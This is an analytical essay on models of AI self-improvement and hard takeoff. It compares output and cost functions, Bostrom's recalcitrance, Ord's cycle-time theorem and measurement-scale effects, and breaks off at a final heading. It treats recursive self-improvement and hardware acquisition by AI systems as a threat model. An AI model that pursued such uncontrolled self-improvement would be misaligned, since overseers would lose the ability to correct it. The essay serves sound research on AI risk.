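# Returns to intelligence and whether a hard takeoff needs them to be superlinear

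## A model in which output and cost both depend on intelligence

An AI system that can do AI research could help to build a more capable successor, which could then do the same. If each gain in capability speeds up the next, researchers call the process an intelligence explosion. A hard takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to months. Whether either could happen depends on how much more work a smarter mind gets done, and on how much work it takes to make a mind smarter still.

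Suppose a mind at intelligence level I does P(I) units of useful research work per month, and suppose that raising its intelligence by one point from that level takes C(I) units of the same work. If the mind spends all its working time on improving itself, or on building a successor, which here comes to the same thing, then it gains

dI/dt = P(I) / C(I)

points per month. P is the output function and C is the cost function. At level I the next point takes C(I)/P(I) months, so the time to climb from a starting level to any target is the sum of all those waits:

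T = ∫ C(I)/P(I) dI, taken from the starting level to the target.

In this model, how fast a mind improves depends on both its output, P, and the cost of the next point of intelligence, C. The common claim that a hard takeoff needs superlinear output, meaning output that rises more than in proportion to intelligence, leaves out C. A mind can become far more productive and still improve more slowly if C rises faster than P, and it can speed up with very little gain in productivity if C falls enough.

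This crude model has a single mind whose intelligence is one number, with no human helpers, no experiments that take a fixed time and no way to buy more chips. It is still enough to test the claim, because people usually make the claim at this level of abstraction.

### Power laws

Let output P be proportional to I^p, where I is intelligence, and let C, the work needed to gain each point of intelligence, be proportional to I^c. Output is linear in intelligence when p = 1, sublinear when p is below 1, and superlinear when p is above 1. Every point takes the same amount of work when c = 0. As intelligence rises, each point takes more work if c is positive and less if c is negative. The ratio P/C is then proportional to I^(p−c), so only the difference between the exponents matters.

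IQ tests rank people within a population and give the average person a score of 100. Nobody knows what a score of 400 would mean, so this model treats IQ as a plain number, like a length in metres. If a mind at IQ 100 needs one month to gain its next point, the equation becomes dI/dt = (I/100)^(p−c), which gives the following times.

| Output exponent p | Cost exponent c | p − c | Months to IQ 200 | Months to IQ 400 | Long run |
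|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 139 | exponential growth |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 50 | 75 | singularity at 100 months |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 59 | 100 | singularity at 200 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 83 | 200 | acceleration, no singularity |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 300 | one point a month |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 150 | 750 | slowing |

When p − c equals 1, intelligence doubles every 69 months, which is exponential growth. When p − c equals 2, the first doubling takes 50 months, the next 25, the next 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 months. This is a finite-time singularity, in which the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. No physical system can do that, so the model must fail by then. When p − c equals 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before (83 months, then 117, then 166). The mind gains points faster and faster but takes longer and longer to double.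 When p − c is below zero, each point takes longer to gain than the last, but intelligence still grows without limit.

Two rows of the table contradict the common claim. With p = 0.5 and c = −1, output is sublinear: at IQ 400 the mind does only twice the work it did at 100. But each point takes a quarter as much work to gain, so the mind improves eight times as fast, and a singularity follows. With p = 2 and c = 1.5, output is strongly superlinear. At IQ 400 the mind does sixteen times the work it did at 100, but each point takes eight times as much work to gain, so the mind improves only twice as fast and never reaches a singularity.

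A negative c seems less odd when gains are measured in percentages. A 1 per cent gain is one point at IQ 100 and two points at IQ 200. If c = −1, each point takes half as much work at IQ 200 as at IQ 100, so a 1 per cent gain takes the same work at every level. This would describe a programmer who can always find another trick worth 1 per cent with a week of effort. Whether AI research is like this is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement described below is about it.

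The cases so far don't show whether a takeoff would be hard, because their starting pace of one point a month was arbitrary. If the linear case (p = 1, c = 0) runs a hundred times faster, the first point takes about seven hours, the first doubling takes three weeks, and a thousandfold gain takes seven months. This is a hard takeoff, even though output is linear, cost is constant and there is no singularity. If the p − c = 2 case runs a hundred times slower, it still reaches a singularity, but only after 833 years, and the first doubling takes more than four centuries. The exponents determine the shape of the curve, but how long the climb takes depends just as much on the starting pace.

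### Exponential curves

Someone who thinks in IQ points may find it more natural to assume that output grows by a fixed factor every so many points than to use a power law. Suppose cost is constant and output doubles every 15 points, which is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) on an IQ test. If the mind again starts by gaining one point a month, it reaches 115 after 10.8 months and 130 after 16.2, and the singularity comes at 21.6 months (15 divided by the natural logarithm of 2).

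If cost also doubles every 15 IQ points, the two effects cancel. At IQ 160 the mind does sixteen times as much work as it did at 100, but each new point takes sixteen times as much work, so progress stays at one point a month indefinitely. If cost doubles every 10 points instead, progress slows even as the mind becomes more productive. By IQ 160, output has risen 16-fold and cost 64-fold, so the next point will take four months. Reaching 160 takes about 130 months. If cost doubles only every 20 points, the model again reaches a singularity, at 87 months.

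Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) describes a version of the first case, with exponential output and constant cost, in which chip engineers are software running on the chips they design. Chip speed doubles with every eighteen months the engineers experience. After the first eighteen calendar months they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to three years. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant this as an illustration of feedback, not as a forecast, and considered faster minds a less interesting case than smarter ones.

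The essay also includes a stretch in which ten years of research yield no faster chips. In the terms used here, that is a hump in the cost function. How long the hump delays the engineers depends on where it sits on the scale as well as on its height, because they run faster the further along they are. At 64 times human speed, they get through ten years of stalled research in under two months. A hump of the same height near the starting point would take them close to the full ten years.

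### When the claim holds

Superlinear output is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a singularity, and a fast takeoff does not need it either. The claim that a hard takeoff requires it is correct, or very nearly so, if each point of intelligence takes the same amount of work at every level and "hard takeoff" means a singularity rather than just a fast rise. In that case c = 0, so p − c equals p, and p has to exceed 1.

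The qualifier "very nearly" is needed because some superlinear output functions still don't produce a singularity. Suppose cost is constant and output is proportional to I × (1 + ln(I/100)), which rises a little faster than I. From the same start of one point a month, the mind reaches about IQ 560 after 100 months and about 59,500 after 200. Its growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. With constant cost, a singularity occurs exactly when the integral of 1/P(I) from the starting level to infinity is finite, and for this function the integral is infinite. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this class of growth deserves more attention than it gets, and also considers the effects of improvement in discrete cycles and of changing the scale of measurement.

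At the other end, output can be so sublinear that it is almost flat. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, considers the case where intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. The post presents this as a plausible description of the problem of designing machines. If cost is held constant, output of this form rules out a singularity, but a cost function that fell fast enough would make one possible again.

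### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two-part model its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes optimization power as design effort weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence above the current level. These are the same as P and C, except that Bostrom counts everyone's effort, including that of the project's staff and of researchers elsewhere, while P(I) covers only the system's own work.

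The difference matters at the start of the process, when humans still do most of the work. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, describes what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system's own actions mainly drive its further improvement. A gain in the system's intelligence adds little to the total effort before the crossover, but afterward the feedback is nearly complete and dI/dt = P/C is a fair description.

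Bostrom then assumes that doubling a system's intelligence doubles its optimization power, so output is linear (p = 1) in both of the book's worked examples. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. In the second, recalcitrance falls as 1/I (c = −1) and growth is faster. Human effort stays constant and, before the crossover, doubles the system's capability every eighteen months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much as the humans do. Its capability next doubles in 7.5 months, and in the equation it becomes infinite eighteen months after the crossover. The most widely cited mathematical example of an intelligence explosion therefore has linear output, and its faster-than-exponential growth comes entirely from falling recalcitrance.

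Ben Hoffman later put the same model into one line. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, writes dI/dt = A·I^α, where A is a constant that sets the pace, and sorts the outcomes by α:

- α = 0: increasing recalcitrance and constant progress
- α between 0 and 1: increasing recalcitrance and polynomial progress
- α = 1: constant recalcitrance and exponential progress
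- α above 1: declining recalcitrance and a singularity

This agrees with the table of power laws above, where α is p − c. But Hoffman follows Bostrom in treating intelligence as a quantity of optimization power, which fixes p at 1, so α is 1 − c. The list's descriptions of recalcitrance depend on that choice. If p can vary, an α of 1.5 could also mean that output rises as I² while recalcitrance rises moderately. A singularity therefore doesn't require declining recalcitrance, and reading the list as if it did is the mirror image of the mistake this section started with.

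In the second model in Hoffman's post, an AI project divides its effort between improving its software S and earning money to buy hardware H, and its intelligence depends on S^α × H^β (α here is a new exponent). Growth is polynomial if the two exponents sum to less than 1, exponential if they sum to exactly 1, and leads to a singularity if they sum to more than 1. If both exponents are 0.6, doubling only the software or only the hardware multiplies intelligence by about 1.5. Each input has diminishing returns by itself, but together they give a singularity because the project reinvests in both. Evidence of diminishing returns to one input is therefore weak evidence about the whole loop, as long as the other input can grow too.

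Bostrom cites the history of computing as a reason to think that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If roughly constant effort has doubled computing capability about every eighteen months, the effort needed for each additional unit of capability must have fallen in inverse proportion to capability. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, citing an estimate that the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

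That objection is right about the history but weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. The research cost of a doubling rose by a factor of 18, so the cost of one additional transistor's worth of capacity still fell enormously. Fitting a power law to those two figures gives a c of about −0.8 instead of −1. With linear output, p − c is then about 1.8, which still produces a singularity.

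Thorstad's other, more fundamental objection is that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. Exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and similarly modest gains in protein folding and weather prediction. If those measures are the right scale for I, then each point requires a fixed number of hardware doublings, and each doubling costs a little more than the last, so the cost per point rises slowly instead of falling. But using that scale also means re-estimating how much research a mind does at each level, which game ratings don't measure. If research output doubled with every doubling of hardware, it would be exponential in points, and the model would again produce a singularity. The objection therefore removes Bostrom's support for a falling cost function but does not settle whether there is an explosion.

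Bostrom's argument also has a gap in the middle. *Superintelligence 6* lays out the case for a fast or moderate takeoff in numbered steps, one of which is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Much of the chapter's case for low recalcitrance rests on gains that a system can collect only once, such as buying more hardware or reading what humanity has already written. A commenter on the guide doubts that these gains would still be available when an AI reached human level, since its builders would probably have used them to get it there. Even if some were left, a one-time gain lowers C over a short stretch of the scale and does not make it fall as 1/I all the way up.

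### An argument from cost alone

The writer Ramez Naam made the opposite mistake, arguing against a hard takeoff almost entirely from the cost side. Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, which makes output linear in intelligence, and then supposes that minds get disproportionately harder to create as they get smarter, perhaps with the square of their intelligence or exponentially. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's conclusion: "Almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs."

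In Naam's example, if designing a mind is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Two units of work would produce a mind of level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2. But this assumes that each AI starts from scratch and works for one fixed period. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out, the AI could copy itself with almost no work, producing a mind 100 per cent as intelligent, and then continue working from there.

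Naam's assumption gives a milder result in this equation than the one he reports. If the total work needed to reach level I grows as I², the work needed for one more point grows as I, so c = 1. With p = 1, progress is then steady, neither running away nor converging on a limit. If the total work grows as I³, c = 2 and progress slows down, again without a limit. Naam is right that quadratic difficulty prevents a singularity when output is linear. It would not prevent one if p were above 2, and his argument gives no evidence about whether it is.

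*Complexity no Bar to AI* also objects that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed. One can read the same curve as showing that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, which sets no ceiling for an AI that can acquire more computers. This argument doesn't fit the simplest form of the model, where the work done depends only on one mind's own intelligence. It needs something like Hoffman's two-input version.

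### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) frames the central question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional cognitive work a mind gains by working on better algorithms, faster computers or larger brains. The paper describes these returns with a number k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle", a k slightly above 1 gives a slow "intelligence combustion" comparable to ordinary economic growth, and a k far above 1 gives an explosion.

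This is a framing rather than a model, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is informal. The number k combines output and cost, so a high k could reflect either a very productive mind or an easy problem, and the framing gives no way to tell which. The paper proposes, as the next step, that all sides state their positions as explicit growth curves so that others can check which ones the historical record rules out.

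The framing does show the importance of pace, which the debate over exponents tends to obscure. In the first nuclear pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, with disastrous results. Yudkowsky's description of a hard takeoff accordingly has two parts, a k well above 1 and a short time between investment and return. A footnote compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second would grow more than six-thousandfold over the year. Yudkowsky's description does not require output to be superlinear.

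Whether growth fizzles depends heavily on what the mind is assumed to reinvest. In the paper's argument for the fizzle, an amount of work w yields a return of log(w), and the mind adds that return to the original w and tries again. With w = 100, the successive results are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so growth stops almost immediately. The logarithmic case from Princeton CITP assumes equally poor returns, yet it keeps growing forever, slightly faster than a straight line. In the fizzle, the mind has only one initial amount of work to invest, plus a small return. In dI/dt = P/C, it puts in a new month of work every month, and it still gains something even if each additional month yields less.

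The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier made the same kind of assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis. As Thorstad reports it, the thesis is that a mind's skill at designing other minds grows at least in proportion to its intelligence, at every level. Chalmers supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in design capacity led to a large difference in what got designed. Thorstad replies that the example conflates intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. In the model's terms, Chalmers has assumed a shape for P that he needed to support with evidence. Thorstad adds that a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot establish what happens over a long rise in intelligence.

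*Why AI may not foom* makes the same separation in a simpler form. It represents each possible improvement by two numbers: the factor by which it multiplies performance, say 1.1, and the intellectual labour it takes. If these numbers were the same for every improvement, each would take 1/1.1 as long as the one before, and infinitely many improvements would take only eleven times as long as the first. Linear output and constant labour per improvement would therefore be enough for a singularity. The concern in the essay is that an AI will make the easy and fruitful improvements first, after which the labour rises and the factor shrinks.

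### Roth and Christiano on diminishing returns

The computer scientist Aaron Roth tested how much the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the absence of diminishing returns. In his toy model, research R accumulates at a rate equal to the system's current intelligence I, which is a function of the research accumulated so far, I = f(R). Roth tries f(R) = R^a with various exponents. Intelligence grows linearly with time if a is 1/2, as the square of time if a is 2/3, and exponentially only if a is 1. Roth concludes that the argument relies on intelligence design being one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns on effort, which seems unlikely to him.

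Roth's model is a special case of dI/dt = P/C. The rate of research equals I, so p = 1, and the cost function accounts for all the diminishing returns. If intelligence is proportional to R^a, where R is cumulative research, then the research needed for one more point of intelligence is proportional to I^(1/a − 1), so c = 1/a − 1. Progress is steady when a is 1/2 (c = 1), exponential when a is 1 (c = 0), and reaches a singularity when a is above 1 (c is negative). Roth notes that the exponential case requires a to be exactly 1 and that any higher value gives a singularity.

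Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed Roth's choice of baseline. Roth had treated a = 1 as the case of no diminishing returns, and so as the most generous possible assumption. Christiano replied that a linear f means each clever trick adds a fixed absolute amount. It is about as natural to expect each trick to add a fixed percentage, and that seems to be the more common pattern in technology. He pointed to semiconductors, where output and research spending have both grown exponentially but output has grown faster, which corresponds to an a above 1.

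Roth was answering a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI that makes forty breakthroughs a year, each of which adds 10 per cent to its speed. The resulting growth is faster than exponential, though Alexander calls it exponential. The first breakthrough takes nine days and each later one takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into about a hundred days. Roth's most generous case was therefore much less generous than Alexander's story. Roth accepted the point about percentage gains and said that it had not occurred to him.

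The exchange did not establish that AI research works in percentages. Christiano thought that one has to look at data to tell, and that neither pattern should be the default. He also argued that if the system can use its output to build more computers, even weak returns to research lead to a singularity, because the number of machines and the quality of the software multiply each other. He thought this might stretch the process from weeks to years, which matters for hard takeoff in particular rather than for explosive growth in general.

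### The hard intelligence hypothesis

One writer in this literature, the pseudonymous blogger DragonGod, does argue that explosive self-improvement is feasible only if returns on intelligence are superlinear over some non-trivial interval of intelligence. In 2022 DragonGod proposed the "hard intelligence hypothesis", that these returns scale sublinearly with the resources used to increase intelligence. If so, in a line of AI systems that each build the next, an early step might take one month and a later one six, or the gain per step might shrink from 50 points to 20. DragonGod asks those who believe in explosive self-improvement to show that a superlinear interval exists.

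DragonGod plots the improvement that a system makes in its successor against the system's own intelligence, holding constant effort such as time, computing power and data. A smarter system does more with the same time and machines, so the curve already includes its productivity, along with the difficulty of the next step. The curve is therefore P/C, the whole right-hand side of the equation, rather than P alone.

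On that reading, the requirement of superlinearity means p − c > 1, which is the correct condition for a singularity on the power-law curves. A mind with p = 0.5 and c = −1 meets it even though its output is sublinear, while a mind with p = 2 and c = 1.5 fails it even though its output is superlinear. Applying the requirement to research output per IQ point would give the wrong answer in both cases. That mistake would be easy to make because "returns on intelligence" can describe either curve.

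Requiring a superlinear interval in P or P/C is too strong a condition for hard takeoff. The linear case run a hundred times faster has no such interval, yet intelligence doubles in three weeks. DragonGod's second test is too weak. Under that test, a fast takeoff follows if the time between generations shortens or the gain per generation grows. With p = 2 and c = 1.5, the gain per month grows from one point at IQ 100 to two points at IQ 400, but that increase takes almost seventeen years.

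The hypothesis may well be true, though DragonGod called it a strong intuition and did not claim to have demonstrated it. If it holds over the whole range above human level, it rules out a singularity on the scale DragonGod uses. Ruling out a hard takeoff would also require knowing how long the first few steps take.

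## Toby Ord's model of cycle time and measurement scale

AI developers train a model for weeks or months and test it before using it to develop its successor, whereas the equation dI/dt = P/C assumes that every gain in intelligence helps with the next one immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, models the effect of this delay. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He concludes that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. He also shows that whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on how one measures capability, which is a problem for any claim about "superlinear" returns.

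### Between exponential growth and a singularity

Ord starts with the continuous case. He writes A for a system's capability and f(A) for the rate at which it grows, so f is P/C in a single symbol. Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. The test for a singularity is the same as before, with f in place of P. The date of the singularity,

t* = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, taken from the starting level to infinity,

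has to be finite. For power laws these two conditions coincide, since any exponent above 1 meets both. Anyone who models self-improvement only with power laws will therefore tend to assume that growth faster than exponential must end in a singularity.

The function f(A) = A log A is a counterexample. A outgrows every exponential, as with the barely superlinear output function described earlier, but it never reaches infinity, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit. The logarithm of A grows exponentially. If it doubles every year and A starts at 10, then A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years, A has 1,025 digits.

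The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same boundary earlier, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He showed that a growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no singularity, then squared the logarithmic factor and found that "the singularity is back". The same pattern holds with more logarithms. A growth rate of A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential that never reaches infinity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity again.

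This zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and Ord concedes that it would matter little if the continuous model were complete. He gives one way growth could fall within it. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A. But if ideas get harder to find, or researchers duplicate each other's work, growth could easily drop out of the zone.

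### When each cycle takes time

Now let capability rise in steps, so that a cycle starting at level Aₙ ends at

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, then in the continuous model, with time in months, A reaches infinity after one month. In steps of one month, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes 10 trillion at the end of the sixth month, but it is finite at every date. This is true for any choice of f, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. It is also true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

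A singularity therefore needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞.

The cycle times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. Even enormous gains can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly.

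Ord gives one example without a singularity and one with a singularity. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. The cycle times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 months, and only adds 1/n to A. These cycle times add up to about 100.6 months, while the gains have no finite total, so A reaches infinity in that time.

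This classification is a poor guide to speed. If A starts at 1, the process without a singularity takes it to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after 2.1 months, a number with 620 digits. The process with a singularity has added about 69 to A after 50 months, and about 1,900 by one second before the singularity. For anyone worried about a sudden jump in capability, the process without a singularity is much more concerning.

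Ord also considers a continuous equation in which current growth depends on capability at an earlier time, and finds that a fixed delay rules out a singularity there too. The result therefore doesn't require discrete steps. It holds because a gain can't compound until it has gone through a full cycle.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early model in which the loop speeds up. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that the pace of this progress is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

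Ord retells the idea as a series of cycles in which AI takes over improving chips. The pattern is the same as with Yudkowsky's chip engineers, except that the first doubling of speed takes two years instead of eighteen months. The next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on, so the whole series fits into four years. Both examples satisfy the theorem because each cycle doubles the speed and takes half as long as the one before.

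Solomonoff's own equations are continuous and include money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, as a multiple of the original human one. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start. Then

dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = k c,

where R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers and k is set so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, that date is 4.6 years away. If it buys a tenth as much, the date is about 11 years away, and for a hundredth it is 21.5.

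Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In the equations, the community passes a hundredfold about six weeks before that date, so most of the growth comes when he trusted the equations least.

In an afterthought to the essay, he wrote that a machine with n times the processing capacity should have much more than n times the scientific productivity, because its parts can share information better than separate scientists can. The equations don't include this superlinear effect. Research output in them is proportional to c, and the singularity comes from the falling price of computing.

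In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce a singularity. In his model, computers add to the world's knowledge W at a rate equal to their total power V. If each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, the result is a singularity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He then tried V = W, which gave only exponential growth, and V = W², which gave a singularity. The squared case requires only that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

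The same distinction applies to cycle times. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, and the first cycle takes two years, the next ones take a year, eight months, six months and so on. A thousand cycles take about fifteen years, and the total grows without limit as more are added. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the first three cycles take two years, six months and just under three months, and even infinitely many cycles take only about 3.3 years in total.

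These models share a weak point in assuming that the whole cycle speeds up when the researchers do. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that an earlier version of the chip story was implausible, partly because nothing justified an endless series of doublings. In *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, Jones (1999) objected that the story left out hardware development. An AI might be a brilliant chip designer, but the software that turns its design into a chip layout would run no faster for the AI than for a human, and a factory would still have to make the chip.

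### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Among the loops that might contribute to self-improvement, developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and finding a better way to pretrain a model (the long first stage of its training) takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, takes seconds. The very short loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

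The effect of a minimum cycle time depends on its length. In the table, each cycle doubles capability, and the cycles last two years, one year, six months and so on, but never less than the given minimum.

| Shortest possible cycle | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 week | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 month | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 12.0 |
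| 1 year | 11.0 | 21.0 |

Only the top row has a singularity, but while capability grows a millionfold, that row is hard to tell apart from the one with a minimum cycle time of one week. With a one-month minimum, capability goes from 32 to 1,024 times its starting level in five months. With a one-year minimum, it at most doubles each year. Any minimum therefore rules out a singularity, but capability can still rise very fast unless the minimum is long.

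Even the top row might not count as a hard takeoff. If the starting point is human-level AI, the first doubling takes two years and the passage to far superhuman AI takes four, which is too slow for the definition even if it ends in a singularity.

Cycle length limits growth in a similar way in a different model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number R that compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next. More researchers or more chips can make this happen sooner, but for a fixed cycle length the growth rate can't exceed ln(R) divided by that length, or a factor of R per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of the improvement can at most double every six months, whatever the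 developer spends. The formula covers small departures from an existing path, so it doesn't cap total capability.

Ord uses the idea of a minimum to sketch how an intelligence explosion would probably go:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the research and cycles get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. In this phase growth is faster than exponential.
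3. Cycles reach their minimum length. If each one still adds a fixed percentage, growth is exponential again, now at machine pace.
4. The gains shrink as capability approaches some ceiling, and the curve levels off.

The third phase depends on each cycle raising capability by a fixed percentage, an assumption Ord finds quite plausible but does not derive. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, capability would rise in a straight line once the cycles stopped shortening. The ceiling is also uncertain. It might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and could lie well below the best physically possible mind.

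A hard takeoff could happen in the second or third phase without a singularity, and Ord says explicitly that his result is no reason for comfort. If AI made research ten times faster, capability would follow A(10t) instead of the old human-driven curve A(t). Each year would then bring a decade of progress, though the curve would keep the same shape. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accordingly defines an intelligence explosion by its speed, as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less.

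### The same progress on different scales

So far we have assumed that the differences between values of A are meaningful, which is doubtful for chess. Princeton CITP based part of its argument against an intelligence explosion on chess ratings, which rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player 100 points ahead of another should win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Another 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, to about 3.2 to 1.

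Elo is therefore a logarithm of playing strength, if strength means the odds of winning against a fixed opponent. A program that gains 100 points every two years becomes 1.8 times as strong in that time, so its strength grows exponentially. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that some readers made this objection at the time, and Ord makes it too. The original post called Elo the natural measure of skill. Chess results fit a scale of points and a scale of odds equally well, so the straight line alone can't show that returns are diminishing.

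Measures of general AI capability have the same problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two popular graphs of AI progress. Progress looks like a shallow straight line on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, but it curves steeply upward on the time horizon of the evaluation group METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The post argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing, since the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

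A short substitution shows what this does to "superlinear". Let output be P = I and let each point of I take one unit of work, so that dI/dt = I. Output is linear and growth is exponential. Now measure the same minds on the scale J = ln I. Since I = e^J, output is

P = e^J,

which is exponential in J. The cost changes as well. A small step in J corresponds to a step I times as large on the old scale, so each unit of J takes e^J units of work. The growth rate is then

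dJ/dt = e^J / e^J = 1,

and J rises in a straight line. Output has gone from linear to steeply superlinear and growth from exponential to linear, although nothing about the minds has changed.

There is no better reason to treat IQ as the right scale. Test makers convert people's ranks into scores that form a bell curve. A score of 115 means doing better than about 84 per cent of people, and a score of 130 better than about 98 per cent. Nobody has measured how much more intelligence one score represents than the other. Stretching or compressing the upper end of the scale would not change anyone's rank. The top-ranked person among eight billion would score about 195, and there are no ranks beyond that to determine how higher scores should be spaced.

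Suppose that every 15 IQ points correspond to a doubling on some underlying scale I, and that research output is proportional to I. If each IQ point also takes the same amount of work, this is the earlier case that reached a singularity after 21.6 months. Output is exponential in IQ, which seems to cause the singularity. On the scale I, output is linear and the work needed for each unit falls as 1/I, as in Bostrom's second example, so the falling amount of work seems to be the cause. The singularity comes at the same time on both scales, so people who disagree about whether it required superlinear output may be describing the same process.

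### What survives a change of scale

Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. I and ln I are similar in this sense. If one reaches infinity at a certain date, the other does so on the same date. Whether there is a singularity therefore doesn't depend on which of the two a researcher uses.

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the measurement scale. When A grows at the rate A log A, A is a double exponential, log A is an ordinary exponential, and log(log A) is a straight line. More generally, any steady growth that continues forever without a singularity becomes a straight line if we score each level of capability by the date on which the system reaches it. This scale is similar to the original because the dates go on forever. The rescaling fails for singular growth because the dates never get past t*, the time of the singularity.

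Measures that look reasonable can behave very differently when applied to the same system. A system that fails one task in 100 averages 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails one task in 1,000 averages 1,000. As reliability approaches 100 per cent, this average goes to infinity, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could go to infinity in much the same way. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, might do so too, since even unlimited amounts of it might leave a system poor at work whose quality is hard to grade.

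The time a takeoff takes does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a laboratory takes three months to go from a system that matches its own researchers to one that outclasses every human expert, that interval is three months on any scale. Calling this a hard takeoff requires judgement to recognise the two systems, but it doesn't require knowing how many units of intelligence separate them. The speed of a takeoff is therefore a better-defined question than whether its returns were superlinear.

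### What a finite stretch of data can show

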